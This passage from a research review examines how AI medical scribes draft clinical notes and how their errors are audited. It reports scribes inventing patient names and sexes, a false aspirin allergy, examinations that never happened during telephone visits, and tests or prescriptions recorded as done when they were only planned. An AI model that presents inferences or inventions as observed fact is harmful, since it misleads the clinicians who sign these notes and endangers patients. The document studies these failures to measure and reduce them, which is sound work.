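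The 31.3% rate depends on the team's choice of consultations. Among the notes from the British recordings, 43.4% had a verified failure, compared with 18.3% for the scripts with planted details and 13.5% for the team's other scripts. The rate also depends on the scribes' lack of access to a chart. Without one, they sometimes made up the patient's name or sex, and two of them turned words like "yesterday" into calendar dates. Excluding both kinds of error lowers the rate to 24.8%. The rate for scribes connected to a chart could still differ, because they might also avoid other errors or make new ones.

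The method also misses errors. The reviewing models checked only errors proposed by at least one of the twelve searches, and nobody examined the 7,780 candidates that Claude Opus 5 had discarded as unimportant. Under the team's definition of a failure, the true rate is therefore probably higher than 31.3%, unless the reviewing models also confirmed many errors that weren't real.

### What the clinicians' checks can show

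Two clinicians checked for false positives. Fox, the physician who designed the method, reviewed 30 candidates without knowing the models' results. He upheld 20 of the 21 that the models had verified. An independent clinician later reviewed a different sample and upheld all 12 verified findings in it.

These results suggest that most of the 618 findings are real. But the clinicians saw only 33 of them, so the 95% confidence intervals are wide, from 77% to 99% for Fox and from 76% to 100% for his colleague.

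The clinicians also judged as genuine all 13 candidate errors in the samples that the models had rated important but rejected. The models may have been very strict, in which case a clinician with ordinary standards would have counted many more failures. Or clinicians may tend to agree when shown a supposed error and asked whether it is real. Between them, the two clinicians accepted 45 of the 46 items they saw. Fox and colleagues concede that they can't distinguish between these explanations, because they didn't include any supposed errors they knew to be false.

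Both clinicians reviewed only candidates that software had found, so the checks provide no information about the errors it missed. The clinicians also reviewed no items in common, so their rate of agreement is unknown.

### The same candidates under a different instruction

Fox and colleagues also measured how much their result depended on the instruction they gave the reviewing models. They drew 115 of the 565 notes, which had 1,295 candidate errors, and had Claude Opus 5 review those candidates again with the same evidence and settings but a new instruction.

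The model's original instruction was to be "a hard skeptic" and to reject a candidate if uncertain. The listed grounds for rejection included paraphrase, normal documentation conventions, clinical immateriality and "justified clinical inference". The new instruction was to judge whether a reasonable reviewer would want the point corrected before the note entered the record, even if it was minor, arguable or a matter of documentation practice.

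| Reviewer and instruction | Candidates upheld | Notes with at least one |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, original instruction | 9.3% | 27.8% |
| GPT-5.5, original instruction | 17.8% | 54.8% |
| Both, with GPT-5.4 deciding splits | 10.3% | 27.8% |
| Claude Opus 5, new instruction | 79.0% | 96.5% |

With the new instruction, Claude Opus 5 upheld 902 candidates that it had previously rejected, and rejected none that it had upheld. The scribes' notes were the same throughout. The choice of model also mattered, but less. If the team had used only GPT-5.5 with the original instruction, its headline figure might have been more than half of notes instead of one in three.

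The new instruction also counted matters of style and filing, so the 96.5% does not mean that nearly every note contained a false statement. Text under the wrong heading can be true, for example, yet the share of such candidates that the models upheld rose from 4.3% to 88.5%. Fox and colleagues had also deliberately made their search for candidates over-inclusive.

The experiment also doesn't show how much of the change came from the way the instructions treat inference, because the two instructions differ in how much doubt the reviewer should tolerate, how serious an error must be, and whether a justified inference counts. Isolating the effect of inference would require changing only the line about it.

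### Augnito's two judges

In *Beyond Literal Summarization*, Vachhani and colleagues from Augnito's research group came closer to testing that one line. They had a language model write SOAP notes from 100 anonymised transcripts in several specialties. An AI judge then extracted each note's claims and compared them with the conversation under two sets of rules.

The first judge had to mark a claim as hallucinated if it contained anything nobody had directly stated, and it flagged 35.2% of claims on average. The second judge could accept paraphrases, equivalent medical terms, standard summary phrases and any inference a trained clinician would reasonably draw. It also received entries from a database of medical terms and drug names, checked each claim against facts from all four parts of the note, and could call something a hallucination only after ruling out every other explanation. It flagged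 9.1% of claims, while human annotators flagged 10.4%.

"Strict" has opposite meanings in the two experiments. Fox and colleagues' strict reviewer applied a strict standard to claims that a note was wrong and so found few errors, while Augnito's strict judge applied one to the notes themselves and found many. On inference, Fox and colleagues' strict reviewer had rules similar to those of Augnito's second, more generous judge, because both accept a well-founded conclusion that nobody said.

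The drop from 35.2% to 9.1% overstates the role of inference. For one sample note, Vachhani and colleagues list ten claims that the first judge flagged and the second accepted. Five were inferences, such as the diagnosis of peptic ulcer disease. The other five were only rewordings, including "lisinopril" for the brand name Zestril. The drop therefore reflects both the acceptance of inferences, which is debatable, and the acceptance of rewordings, which hardly anybody would dispute.

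Vachhani and colleagues draw two conclusions from the figures, but the figures support only the first, that the literal judge flagged many claims clinicians considered valid. On average, the judge flagged 35.2% of claims, while the annotators objected to only 10.4%. If they all judged the same claims, the annotators must have accepted flagged claims that made up at least 24.8% of the total.

They also conclude that the second judge achieved "near parity with human judgment". This does not follow, because two reviewers can flag the same number of statements without flagging the same statements. Suppose a note contains 100 statements, of which the annotators flag ten and the judge nine. The judge's nine could all be among the annotators' ten, or none of them could be, and the averages would be the same. In the second case, the judge would have missed every error that the annotators found and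 raised nine false alarms.

A high overall rate of agreement would not settle the matter either. If the judge and the annotators had flagged statements at random, at the rates Augnito measured, they would still have given the same verdict on most of them:

(0.104 × 0.091) + (0.896 × 0.909) ≈ 0.82

Random flagging would thus produce 82% agreement, almost all of it on statements that neither side had flagged. A proper test would compare the verdicts claim by claim and report how many of the errors found by annotators were also flagged by the judge, and how many of the judge's flags the annotators confirmed. The paper includes the distribution of scores across the 100 notes but does not compare the second judge's verdicts on individual claims with the annotators'. It does not give the number of annotators or their instructions, though it includes thanks to one doctor for manually verifying the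 notes.

The second judge may also miss details, since the published verdicts on the sample note include no objection to the unsupported age and "15 pack-year" smoking history. Augnito's argument about inference could still be right, but the company benefits from a definition under which AI notes look better, which is a good reason to ask for the claim-by-claim results.

### Do clinicians agree on what is an error?

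If clinicians reliably recognised the same errors, researchers could use their verdicts to decide which set of rules was right. The available evidence suggests that they often don't. In the ten-clinician preprint that Fox and colleagues cite, agreement on whether flagged errors were genuine scored only 0.24. Scores of this kind subtract the agreement expected from chance:

agreement score = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

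The researchers used a version called Gwet's AC1, in which chance agreement on a yes-or-no question can't exceed 50%. A score of 0.24 therefore means that, on average, two of these clinicians gave the same verdict on at most 62% of the flags, compared with 50% if each had tossed a coin.

Palm and colleagues report much better agreement, 0.94 out of 1, on whether a note contained a hallucination. They used a different measure, though:

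r<sub>WG</sub> = 1 − (variance of the ratings ÷ variance expected if ratings were spread evenly at random)

This makes no allowance for how common each answer is, so reviewers who answer "absent" for most notes will agree often and score well. The question also concerned the note as a whole, so two reviewers who both answered "present" may have had different sentences in mind. Even real agreement about whole notes doesn't show whether reviewers would mark the same statements, and a system that labels individual statements would need them to.

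How many errors clinicians find also depends on whether somebody points them out. Fox and colleagues describe a second preprint, by a vendor's staff, in which unaided clinicians found errors in 6.2% of AI notes and an automated reviewer flagged errors in 24.4% of the same notes. The clinicians may have overlooked real errors, or the software may have raised false alarms. But when Fox and the independent clinician saw candidate errors together with the evidence, they accepted nearly all of them. Taylor and colleagues' physicians also reviewed notes unaided, so the 11.5% they reported may be too low.

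Clinicians also differ on how serious an error is. Fox and the independent clinician graded the findings they had upheld, using the same written scale that AI models had already used to grade them. Neither clinician differed from the models by more than one level, but when they did differ, Fox's grades were always higher and the other clinician's were always lower. A hospital that wants to warn doctors only about serious errors would therefore give different warnings depending on whose grades it used.

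### Notes that people write

Human notes contain unsupported statements as well. Palm and colleagues found them in 20% of physicians' notes, which is surprising because these physicians worked only from the recording. A doctor who has examined the patient may correctly write down something that nobody said, as the therapists in Hossain and colleagues' study often did. Either the physicians made things up in a fifth of their notes, or the reviewers counted some ordinary clinical inferences as hallucinations, and a single yes-or-no question can't distinguish the two.

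The difference between 31% and 20% is more informative than either number because the same reviewers judged both sets of notes by the same standard. It suggests that Suki's scribe added unsupported material more often than physicians who had the same information. However, only one physician in each of the five specialties wrote the human notes, so the result partly reflects the habits of five people. The researchers also excluded some recordings, including those that could identify the patient, and only 126 of the 930 visits they screened qualified. Suki's notes date from October 2024, and language models have improved a great deal since then.

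Reddy and colleagues' larger comparison found a similar pattern. Their raters scored AI notes 0.9 points lower than human notes on a five-point scale for being "free from hallucination", according to a news story that Awesome Capital (2026) reposted. This was one of the smaller gaps. UW Medicine's *AI scribe tools produce lower quality medical notes compared to human clinicians* (2026) reports that the scribes did especially poorly on thoroughness, organisation and usefulness. The widest difference was in the case of a patient with acute low back pain, where human notes averaged 43.8 out of 50 and AI notes 20.3, HealthDay reports.

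The recordings were harder than some real ones. According to NEJM Clinician, two had speakers with accents, one had background noise, and in another both patient and clinician wore masks. The Hospitalist reports that the scribes struggled most with noise and masks. Some of the gap may therefore come from speech recognition rather than the drafting model.

*Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology*, a small outpatient trial, found instead that the AI notes scored higher for overall quality. It compared 18 pairs of notes, one by the clinician and one by the scribe for each appointment. The AI notes averaged 37.06 out of 40 and the clinicians' 34.6. The scribe's notes were more thorough and better organised, as in Palm and colleagues' study, but even here the clinicians' notes scored slightly higher for accuracy (4.83 against 4.67 out of 5).

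People scored higher on accuracy in all three comparisons, though only slightly higher in two of them. All three used versions of the PDQI-9 quality scale, and its scores can depend heavily on the rater. In an older study that Fox and colleagues cite, two raters scored 220 emergency department notes, and their scores were almost uncorrelated (0.07). Reddy and colleagues reduced this problem by having six people rate each note.

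Fox and colleagues' own audit had no human-written notes for comparison, so their 31.3% figure can't be used to tell whether a clinic's records would get better or worse if it adopted a scribe. Omissions also matter to that question, and they are common without AI. *Feasibility of Tailoring Artificial Intelligence–Assisted Ambient Scribes for Intensive Care Unit Rounds* describes them as a particular problem in existing intensive care documentation.

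### Where the audits put inferred statements

None of these audits reports how many statements the model inferred. Each one distributes them among its other categories, often without saying so:

- Taylor and colleagues' physicians counted an undiscussed statement only if it was inaccurate. A wrong inference became a hallucination, and a correct one disappeared from the count.
- Palm and colleagues had one box for hallucination, and each reviewer had to decide whether an inference belonged in it.
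- Biro and colleagues could have put a bad inference under "addition" or "wrong output", and Anderson and colleagues under "commission".
- Fox and colleagues' models had to reject candidates that were justified inferences. These are now among the 5,280 that did not survive, together with paraphrases, trivial points and mistaken accusations.
- Vachhani and colleagues moved reasonable inferences from "hallucinated" to "supported", but did not count them separately from rewordings.

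The last of these allows a very rough estimate. The second judge accepted a net 26% of the claims that the first had flagged, and an unknown share of those were inferences. In the sample note, inferences made up half of the claims listed. Accepted inferences could therefore make up a substantial share of a note, perhaps larger than that of outright hallucinations, but one example chosen by a vendor is not enough to estimate a rate.

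Notes can therefore have a low hallucination rate and still be full of the model's own conclusions. Under Augnito's second set of rules, a draft could contain five inferred diagnoses and score zero for hallucinations, as long as a trained clinician might reasonably have made the same inferences.

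## Where in a note does inference pass for observation or fact?

How easily a reader can recognise an inference depends partly on where it appears in the note. Readers expect opinions under Assessment, so an inferred diagnosis there looks like a judgment. The same kind of guess under Objective looks like something the clinician saw or measured, and in a list of prescriptions it looks like something the clinician did.

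### Three tasks in one document

Roth and Ayers argue in *The Lancet Psychiatry* (September 2026) that an AI scribe does three different things and presents the results as a single document. It organises what the patient reported into a history, infers observations such as the patient's mood and behaviour, and generates clinical reasoning for the assessment and plan.

They distinguish these tasks by comparing what each part of the note asserts with the data the scribe had, regardless of how the software works internally. The clinician who signs the note can't tell whether the product wrote it in a single pass or used a separate model for each section.

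The history is the easiest part of the note to check because the recording contains most of what it should be based on. According to Roth and Ayers, scribes' errors here are mainly omissions, distortions and lost nuance.

The reasoning is harder to classify. Many scribes take the assessment from what the doctor tells the patient at the end of the visit, and the model fills in any steps the doctor leaves out. The assessment can therefore be anything from the doctor's stated reasoning to the model's own. Roth and Ayers imagine a patient who describes mood swings, and a draft that favours bipolar disorder. That conclusion is reasonable from one conversation, but a psychiatrist who has known the patient for years might suspect substance use. She may read the draft before she has made up her own mind, and start from its diagnosis instead of forming her own. Roth and Ayers also think that doctors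 partly work out what they believe by writing the assessment, and may skip that work if the text is already there.

The observations differ from both because the recording often can't confirm them at all.

### The mental status examination

A mental status examination is a psychiatrist's structured description of how a patient looks, moves, speaks and thinks during the visit. Roth and Ayers consider it the clearest case of inference passing for observation, because psychiatrists rarely say these findings aloud. A GP can say "lungs clear" while listening to a chest, but a psychiatrist could damage rapport by announcing that a patient is avoiding eye contact. The scribe has no spoken finding to transcribe, but the template still has a field for one.

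The conversation supports some of these fields better than others. A transcript can show that a patient's thoughts wander from the question. A flat or trembling voice is audible in the recording, but most scribes work mainly from the transcript, which leaves it out. Eye contact, restlessness and the smell of alcohol are in neither the transcript nor the audio.

*Clinician and simulated patient perspectives on ambient AI scribes in psychiatric consultations* (Bokhari, Nawaz and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with eight psychiatrists in Dubai who had tried a scribe with actors as patients. One had seen the scribe record a patient's affect, or visible emotion, as "euphoric" when it was not. Another had started describing behaviour aloud so that the scribe could record it, telling a patient, "I can see that you're fidgeting". This gives the scribe a spoken observation to transcribe, but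 the patient also hears it.

A wrong observation can also affect the rest of the note. In another of Roth and Ayers' examples, a patient with worsening depression has visibly slowed down but still answers questions coherently. The model infers "normal psychomotor activity" from the answers, then writes an assessment that suits outpatient treatment. The two sections agree, which makes the draft more convincing. To catch the error, somebody would have to compare the draft with what the psychiatrist saw, and the scribe has no record of that.

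Roth and Ayers accept that cameras and voice analysis could supply some of the missing data, but they treat missing data and missing labels as separate problems. Readers have always taken this section of a note to be a clinician's direct observation. If software infers restlessness from a video, the finding may well be right, but no clinician has vouched for it, and readers can't tell that from an unlabelled note. Roth and Ayers add that the inferences tend to fail in the cases that matter most clinically.

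Labeling a finding of restlessness as coming from video would be useful even if the software were good. Medicine already accepts many observations made by machines, such as blood pressure readings from an automatic cuff, and video software with a known, low error rate might deserve similar trust. But readers know roughly how a cuff works and when to doubt it, and they could judge the restlessness finding in the same way only if they knew it came from video.

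### What developers should change

Roth and Ayers recommend that developers:

- label every field as transcribed or inferred, and record the basis for each inference;
- leave mental status fields empty, or flag them for the clinician, when the scribe's input can't support them;
- let clinicians turn on, review and evaluate the history, observations and reasoning separately;
- help clinicians record their own observations during the visit or soon afterwards;
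- offer settings that reserve chosen sections, especially the assessment, for the clinician to write.

The scribe in Dubai already did something like the second of these. It marked topics the psychiatrist hadn't covered as "not done", including the patient's forensic history (any involvement with the criminal justice system), and the psychiatrists found this useful. So the same product that reported nonexistent euphoria could also mark missing information as missing.

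Roth and Ayers' article is an argument and contains no original measurements. The journal published it as a Personal View, and they describe the recommendations as their clinical reasoning, not validated guidelines. They say nobody has tested their claims about reviewing and composing text in AI-assisted psychiatry. They also do not estimate how often scribes infer mental status findings, or how often the inferred findings are wrong.

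### Failure types in general medicine

Fox and colleagues provide some counts, though for general medicine rather than psychiatry. They found verified failures in 31.3% of the notes they audited, and grouped most of the 618 findings into 17 types based on how similar their descriptions were. The table lists nine types in which the notes presented something as observed, done or known without good grounds.

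| Failure type | Findings | Distinct errors (estimated) | Consultations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented names and sexes | 93 | 49 | 34 |
| Relative times turned into calendar dates | 44 | 20 | 17 |
| Planned tests recorded as done | 32 | Not given | 11 |
| Examination findings in telephone visits | 42 | 13 | 10 |
| Advice or negative answers nobody gave | 20 | Not given | 8 |
| Options recorded as prescriptions or orders | 14 | Not given | 4 |
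| Unmeasured or garbled values among the vital signs | 13 | Not given | 4 |
| A calendar year invented for a vague date | 21 | Not given | 2 |
| A retracted splint recorded as applied | 11 | 2 | 1 |

The last column best shows how widespread each type is, because duplicate findings and errors shared between products can inflate the other counts. The last four types appeared in four consultations or fewer, which is enough to show that such errors occur but too few to estimate a rate.

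Two of the three scribes wrote up telephone visits as if the doctor had examined the patient. In one call, the doctor said that an examination would normally take place at this point but wasn't possible. The note still included an examination section describing the patient's rash. The description may have been accurate, since the patient could see the rash, but the heading presented the patient's report as the doctor's finding. Roth and Ayers describe the same problem in psychiatry. All 42 findings received the grade "critical", meaning that the error could plausibly change treatment or affect safety. Fox and colleagues don't know how many of their other consultations were remote, so they can't calculate how often a telephone visit produces an invented examination.

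One note made a similar error with a temperature the patient had taken at home, listing it among the vital signs as an observed value and changing it from 37 °C to 13.7 °C. A clinician would probably notice the impossible number, but if the scribe had correctly copied 37 °C, nothing in that section would have shown that the reading came from home.

**Tests and treatments.** In another visit, an ECG (a recording of the heart's electrical activity) still had to be arranged with reception, but the note recorded it as performed that day. All three scribes made this type of error. Elsewhere, a doctor offered a choice between two antibiotics and the note listed both as prescriptions. Of the 46 findings about planned tests and optional treatments, 44 were critical. A doctor also asked whether a previous clinician had explained the risks of aspirin, and the note recorded this advice as given during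 the current visit.

Fox and colleagues may have undercounted this group more than any other. Their reviewing models upheld only 4.5% of the candidates from the search for plans and possibilities written as done or definite, the lowest share of any search, compared with 32.2% for wrong doses and measurements. A wrong dose is easy to prove from the transcript, but deciding whether a note has overstated a plan takes judgment, and the models were instructed to reject any candidate if they could defend what the note said.

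AI-drafted notes can state details that the recording does not support. A patient who introduced himself as John Smith became "a 32-year-old woman". Another patient's name was inaudible, and the note gave it as "Gemzar", a brand of chemotherapy that nobody had mentioned. A chart would usually supply the name and sex, but other gaps in a recording can be more dangerous. In a visit about chest pain, the patient's answer to a question about allergies was inaudible, and the note listed an allergy to aspirin. A false allergy entry could lead a doctor to withhold aspirin, which is a standard early treatment for a suspected heart attack.

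The invented dates are less clear-cut, and the reviewing models rated only 2 of these 44 findings as highly important. One patient said the pain had started "yesterday", and the note dated it August 9, 2026, which depended on when the researchers played the recording. In a real clinic the scribe would know the date of the visit, and converting "yesterday" would be correct and useful. The invented years are harder to defend. "Last December" became December 2025, which conflicted with the age the patient had given.

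Most of these names and dates belong in the history, the part of the note that Roth and Ayers consider best supported. Their list of errors there (omission, distortion and lost nuance) should also include invention. Wrong inferences occur there too. A clinician named Andrews told TechTarget that after a patient said she could try to eat more meat for protein, the scribe wrongly recorded her as a vegetarian.

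Two scribes recorded a thumb splint as applied after the doctor had switched to a wrist brace. The doctor had mentioned the splint, so the scribes did not infer it from indirect evidence, but their notes presented an abandoned proposal as completed treatment. Some notes also contradicted their own plan section. All 11 findings of this type come from this one visit and represent about two distinct errors. Fox and colleagues describe this error type as the only one of their 17 that fits no published category, but a language model made that classification and no person checked it.

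Clinicians have reported similar errors from practice. *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes* (2025) analyses 428 survey responses from 279 physicians. Some physicians described fabricated or misrepresented examination findings, diagnoses, dates and medication recommendations. The survey was open-ended, so it can't show how common these errors were.

### Do clinicians make the drafts less certain?

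A note that records a planned test as completed is more definite than the conversation was. If drafts are often too definite, we would expect clinicians to add words like "possibly" when they edit them.

In *Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation*, Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2026) compared 62,811 note sections from the University of California, each drafted by one of two commercial AI scribes, with the clinicians' final versions. They matched similar sentences in the two versions and counted hedges (terms that express uncertainty, such as "likely" or "may") in the words that clinicians had replaced.

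| Hedging in the replaced text | Sections | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Neither before nor after editing | 52,920 | 84.3% |
| Only after editing | 4,803 | 7.6% |
| Only before editing | 3,135 | 5.0% |
| Both before and after | 1,953 | 3.1% |

Clinicians added hedging to unhedged text about one and a half times as often as they removed it entirely. The most common swap, from "likely" to "possibly", occurred 71 times. Edits that changed the balance between certain and uncertain terms made 3,440 sections less certain and 2,516 more certain.

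Part of this shift may reflect longer text. In sections that contained a hedge, the replaced passages grew from an average of 12.75 words to 19.80. Hedges per 100 words, calculated from the published averages, hardly changed, going from about 2.9 to 3.0 across all sections and from 5.5 to 5.3 in sections that contained a hedge. The word list also makes almost any added sentence more likely to count as a move towards doubt than towards certainty, because 386 of its 536 terms indicate uncertainty and only 46 indicate certainty. The list includes "if" and "or", which often have nothing to do with how sure a doctor is.

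The study could also miss overconfidence in other ways. Its main comparison leaves out the 216,199 sentences that clinicians deleted outright and the 165,939 new ones they inserted, so it wouldn't count a case where a clinician deleted an unjustified diagnosis and wrote a more cautious sentence from scratch. It also wouldn't count overconfident statements that the clinician failed to notice.

Zhou and colleagues also didn't compare the drafts with the conversations, so a doctor who changed "likely" to "possibly" may have been correcting the model, or she may have said "likely" during the visit and later changed her mind. In *Clinicians' Rationale for Editing Ambient AI–Drafted Clinical Notes*, Guo and colleagues (2026) list "overconfident statements without evidence" among the reasons for editing, along with transcription errors and missing details. But according to Zhou and colleagues, clinicians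 in the same interviews also described hedging as ordinary medical style and as legal protection.

The study is good evidence that clinicians adjust how certain a draft sounds, and that they soften it somewhat more often than they strengthen it. It only weakly supports the claim that drafts are generally overconfident, because thousands of edits made the wording more certain, and in endocrinology and urology the average shift was towards greater certainty.

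### Why a note needs some inference

A scribe that wrote down only what people said would produce a poor clinical note. In Fox and colleagues' audit, a doctor told a patient that the symptoms suggested gastroenteritis, but one product's note included the resulting advice without the diagnosis. Fox and colleagues rightly counted this as an omission, because the doctor had named the illness. If she had only thought it, a scribe that never inferred anything would have left the same gap, and the next reader would have had to guess why she gave that advice.

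Doctors often leave parts of the note unsaid. In the Australian outpatient trial described in *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology*, one doctor still had to add parts of the note because "I don't necessarily say everything". The AI notes in that trial scored slightly higher than the clinicians' for synthesis, which covers understanding the patient's condition and developing a plan (4.50 against 4.28 out of 5), though only one reviewer scored them. Another participant complained that the scribe "jumped to conclusions that were not my own".

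Clinicians also value inference in smaller matters of wording. One of the psychiatrists in Dubai asked a patient, "could you hear any voices", and was pleased that the draft said "denied auditory hallucinations". Bokhari and colleagues share the concern about notes that say "denied" when nobody asked, but here the psychiatrist had asked. If the patient said no, the draft only put the exchange into medical language.

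People also fill gaps. In *Clinician-Grounded Quality Assurance for AI-Assisted Psychiatric Intake* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), six psychiatrists and psychologists each interviewed a simulated patient and then completed a form about topics such as family history and drug use. They could choose "unclear/not addressed", but they gave a definite answer in 28% of cases where a topic had never come up. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model that conducted ten interviews, did so in 57% of such cases. The samples are very small, and the model was not working as a scribe.

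These are good reasons to let a scribe translate lay language and propose a diagnosis. Even Roth and Ayers accept that an AI-generated assessment might raise a possibility the clinician had not given enough weight. But they don't apply to examinations, tests and treatments that the note presents as having happened, because a doctor gains nothing from a description of an examination she didn't perform. If the scribe wrote "not examined" or left the field empty, the note would lose no useful information.

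Clinicians can also leave the model less to infer. Roth and Ayers suggest telling the patient the assessment and plan at the end of the visit, so that the scribe can transcribe them. They also advise writing down observations the recording can't contain, such as appearance and movement, as soon as possible, ideally before opening the draft.

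## How can software trace a statement to the conversation and label it?

To label a statement as transcribed or inferred, software must first find the parts of the conversation that support it. It can collect supporting passages and write the note from them, or write the note and then look for support. Both methods produce source links, but they treat inferences differently.

### Collecting facts before writing

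Henry and Gong (2026), in *KOSMOS*, describe a system that collects facts first. It relies on a language model, GPT-5.2, for most of the work:

1. It divides the transcript into numbered turns, each with its speaker.
2. The model replaces pronouns with the words they stand for, unless the meaning is unclear. "It started last week" might become "the cough started last week".
3. The model picks out short mentions, such as a drug, a dose or a length of time. Each one keeps its turn number and gets one of twelve types.
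4. The model groups mentions that belong together. A dose joins the prescription it describes, a new prescription stays apart from a current one, and a symptom stays apart from a diagnosis.
5. Software matches each group to a standard medical term where it can, and the model fills in details from the turns that contain the mentions and the turns next to them.
6. The model adds relationships between the facts, for instance that the clinician ordered a certain test, and lists the turns that support each one.
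7. The model writes the SOAP note and cites the supporting turns or facts after every statement.

In the cough example, the collection would include a dry cough lasting three weeks, with a pointer to the turn where the patient mentioned it. The sentence in the note would carry the same pointer. Because the turn has a speaker, software could label the statement as the patient's words. Nobody said that lisinopril caused the cough, so a model that wrote only from correct facts would leave that claim out.

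*AegisVox* (2026), a study of privacy protection for recorded speech, uses stricter prompts that require every item in a note to cite numbered facts from a fixed list. One prompt also requires an exact quotation from the transcript, which a simple text search can verify, and another tells the model not to infer missing content from general knowledge. *FactsR* (2025), from the company Corti, extracts facts during the visit, which could let a clinician correct a wrong fact before any sentence depends on it.

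Collecting facts first doesn't remove inference, because the model still has to work out what a pronoun refers to and how two facts are related while collecting them. Henry and Gong warn that matching a vague phrase to a precise medical term can add detail that nobody gave. If the system then receives the transcript as well as the facts, it can also write statements that aren't among those facts. Yet the versions that received both had the highest raw scores in Henry and Gong's tests.

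A system that writes only from the extracted facts may leave out too much. When Hossain and colleagues used the KOSMOS extraction prompt on their 45 rehabilitation sessions, the extracted facts contained only 8% to 15% of the medical concepts in the therapists' own notes. The therapists never said some of those concepts aloud, but a note written from these facts alone would still have been very thin.

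### Checking a finished note

The alternative works on any note, including one from a scribe that provides no sources:

1. Split the note into claims that each state a single fact.
2. For each claim, retrieve the passages of the transcript most likely to bear on it. If the transcript is short enough, the checker can read all of it instead.
3. Run an entailment check, which tests whether the claim must be true if the passages are.
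4. Assign a label and store the passages with it.

*Verification Turns Capability Gaps into Routing Decisions* (Fatehi, Ghaffari and colleagues, 2026) describes a version from Optum, an American health services company. One component splits each SOAP section into claims and checks them against the transcript, and another sorts the unsupported claims into four categories and grades their severity. *ASCRIBE* (2026), a system for Thai clinical notes, gives more detailed output. For every point in a draft, it returns a verdict, an explanation, the numbers of the transcript passages it relied on and, where possible, a corrected fact.

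A single yes-or-no check can't separate transcribed statements from inferred ones. The checker could repeat the test and allow itself more outside knowledge each time:

| What the checker may use | Label if the claim then follows |
|---|---|
| The passages alone | Transcribed |
| The passages and definitions, such as brand names and medical synonyms | Transcribed |
| The passages and medical knowledge or assumptions about the patient | Inferred, with the passages and the added premise |
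| Nothing makes it follow or makes it likely | Unsupported |

It would also have to look for contradictions, including corrections later in the visit, before accepting any match.

The two AI judges in *Beyond Literal Summarization* already cover most of this table. A claim that the literal judge flags and the generous judge accepts is usually either a rewording or an inference, so their disagreements are a good place to look for inferred statements. A third judge that accepted only definitions could separate the rewordings from the inferences. Vachhani and colleagues did not test that combination.

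### How "non-penicillin regimen" gets its label

The sample note for the man with burning stomach pain includes a plan to treat *H. pylori* "using a non-penicillin regimen" if the test is positive. Splitting this sentence produces three claims: the test result is pending, a positive result will lead to treatment, and the treatment will contain no penicillin. The third is an example of a claim that can be difficult to trace.

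A search for "penicillin" finds the patient saying, when asked about allergies, that the drug once gave him a rash. A search for "*H. pylori*" finds the doctor explaining that she wants to test for it. These are the two relevant passages, and neither mentions the other's subject.

The entailment check then assumes that both passages are true, so he had a rash from penicillin and the doctor wants to test for the bacterium. It doesn't follow that his treatment will contain no penicillin, because the doctor never mentioned an antibiotic. The claim becomes reasonable only with medical knowledge that neither passage contains, namely that standard treatment for *H. pylori* includes amoxicillin, a type of penicillin.

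penicillin allergy + possible *H. pylori* infection + standard treatment includes a penicillin → choose a different treatment

A useful label would therefore be "Inferred from the penicillin allergy and the *H. pylori* test, assuming that standard treatment includes amoxicillin. No treatment was discussed."

A source link alone wouldn't show most of this. A doctor who clicked on it would probably arrive at the allergy passage, see penicillin in both the note and the conversation, and move on. The link and the allergy would both be correct, but she wouldn't learn from them that she had never chosen a treatment, or that the plan depended on an assumption about which drugs she would otherwise use. She might prefer to refer the man for allergy testing first, since an old rash doesn't always mean a lasting allergy.

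The example also shows that one link per statement may not be enough. Vachhani and colleagues' literal judge failed to connect the treatment with the allergy, partly because it did not compare claims in one section of the note with facts from other sections. Sarkar and colleagues point out that support often comes from several excerpts, which may conflict, and that researchers haven't settled how to represent this.

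### How accurate are the checkers?

Judging a checker requires knowing at least the share of unsupported claims it catches and the share of supported claims it wrongly flags. Published results on clinical conversations rarely include both.

Abridge reports that its own checker caught 97% of the unsupported claims in an internal benchmark of more than 10,000 realistic encounters, compared with 82% for the general-purpose model GPT-4o. The company trained the checker on over 50,000 examples. Its white paper gives no false-alarm rate, which matters because most claims in a note are sound. If 20 of every 1,000 claims were unsupported, a checker that caught 97% of them would flag about 19. If it also flagged 5% of the 980 sound claims, it would raise 49 false alarms, and 28% of its warnings would be correct. With a false-alarm rate of 1%, about two-thirds of its warnings would be correct.

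In Optum's test of 250 synthetic encounters, Fatehi and colleagues report factual scores of 0.992 for notes by GPT-4.1, 0.984 for notes by a much smaller model and 0.989 for the reference notes that came with the data. The checker assigned these scores, so they don't measure how often it was right. The system had also sent rejected drafts back for revision until they passed or had used up three attempts. On the first attempt, only 74.8% of GPT-4.1's notes and 26.8% of the smaller model's passed all the tests.

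The scores also exclude many of the statements that a provenance label should identify. Two of the checker's four categories of unsupported claims cover "ordinary documentation convention" and don't count against a note. One is for negative findings such as "denies chest pain", and the other is for routine wording about possible diagnoses. A note could therefore say that a patient denies a symptom nobody asked about and still get a perfect score.

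Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) ran a more informative test in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*. They corrected notes against the transcripts, introduced one error into a copy of each, and had AI judges score both versions. When the error was an added or altered statement, the eight judge designs scored the flawed note lower in 79% to 94% of pairs, counting ties as half, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

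This is an upper limit on how well the judges could do in a clinic, where no corrected version exists for comparison. In the closest test on single texts, which used clinical texts labelled by physicians, the best of the eight designs detected 51.3% of the errors and wrongly flagged 10% of the correct texts, but it had no transcript to check the texts against. The judges also ran without extended reasoning, which would take more computation but might improve their results.

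Collecting facts first appears to improve citations only slightly. Henry and Gong compared their system, KOSMOS, with one in which GPT-5.2 wrote directly from the transcript and cited turns as it went. On simulated visits from ACI-Bench, a public dataset of transcripts and notes, KOSMOS citations were about 3% more accurate when the model received both the transcript and the full collection of facts.

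### Why an exact quotation may not be enough

Two studies of medical guidelines show what can go wrong even when the source is a clean written text. In *Verifiable by Construction* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), fourteen models answered 222 clinical questions and had to attach an exact quotation to every claim. The table gives results for five of the models, and its last column includes claims for which the researchers later found a better quotation in the same guideline sections.

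| Model | Claims with an exact quotation | Fully supported by it | Fully supported after a new search |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 99.1% | 78.3% | 92.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.3% | 75.6% | 92.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98.0% | 37.1% | 85.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 97.9% | 33.1% | 88.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.5% | 24.9% | 38.6% |

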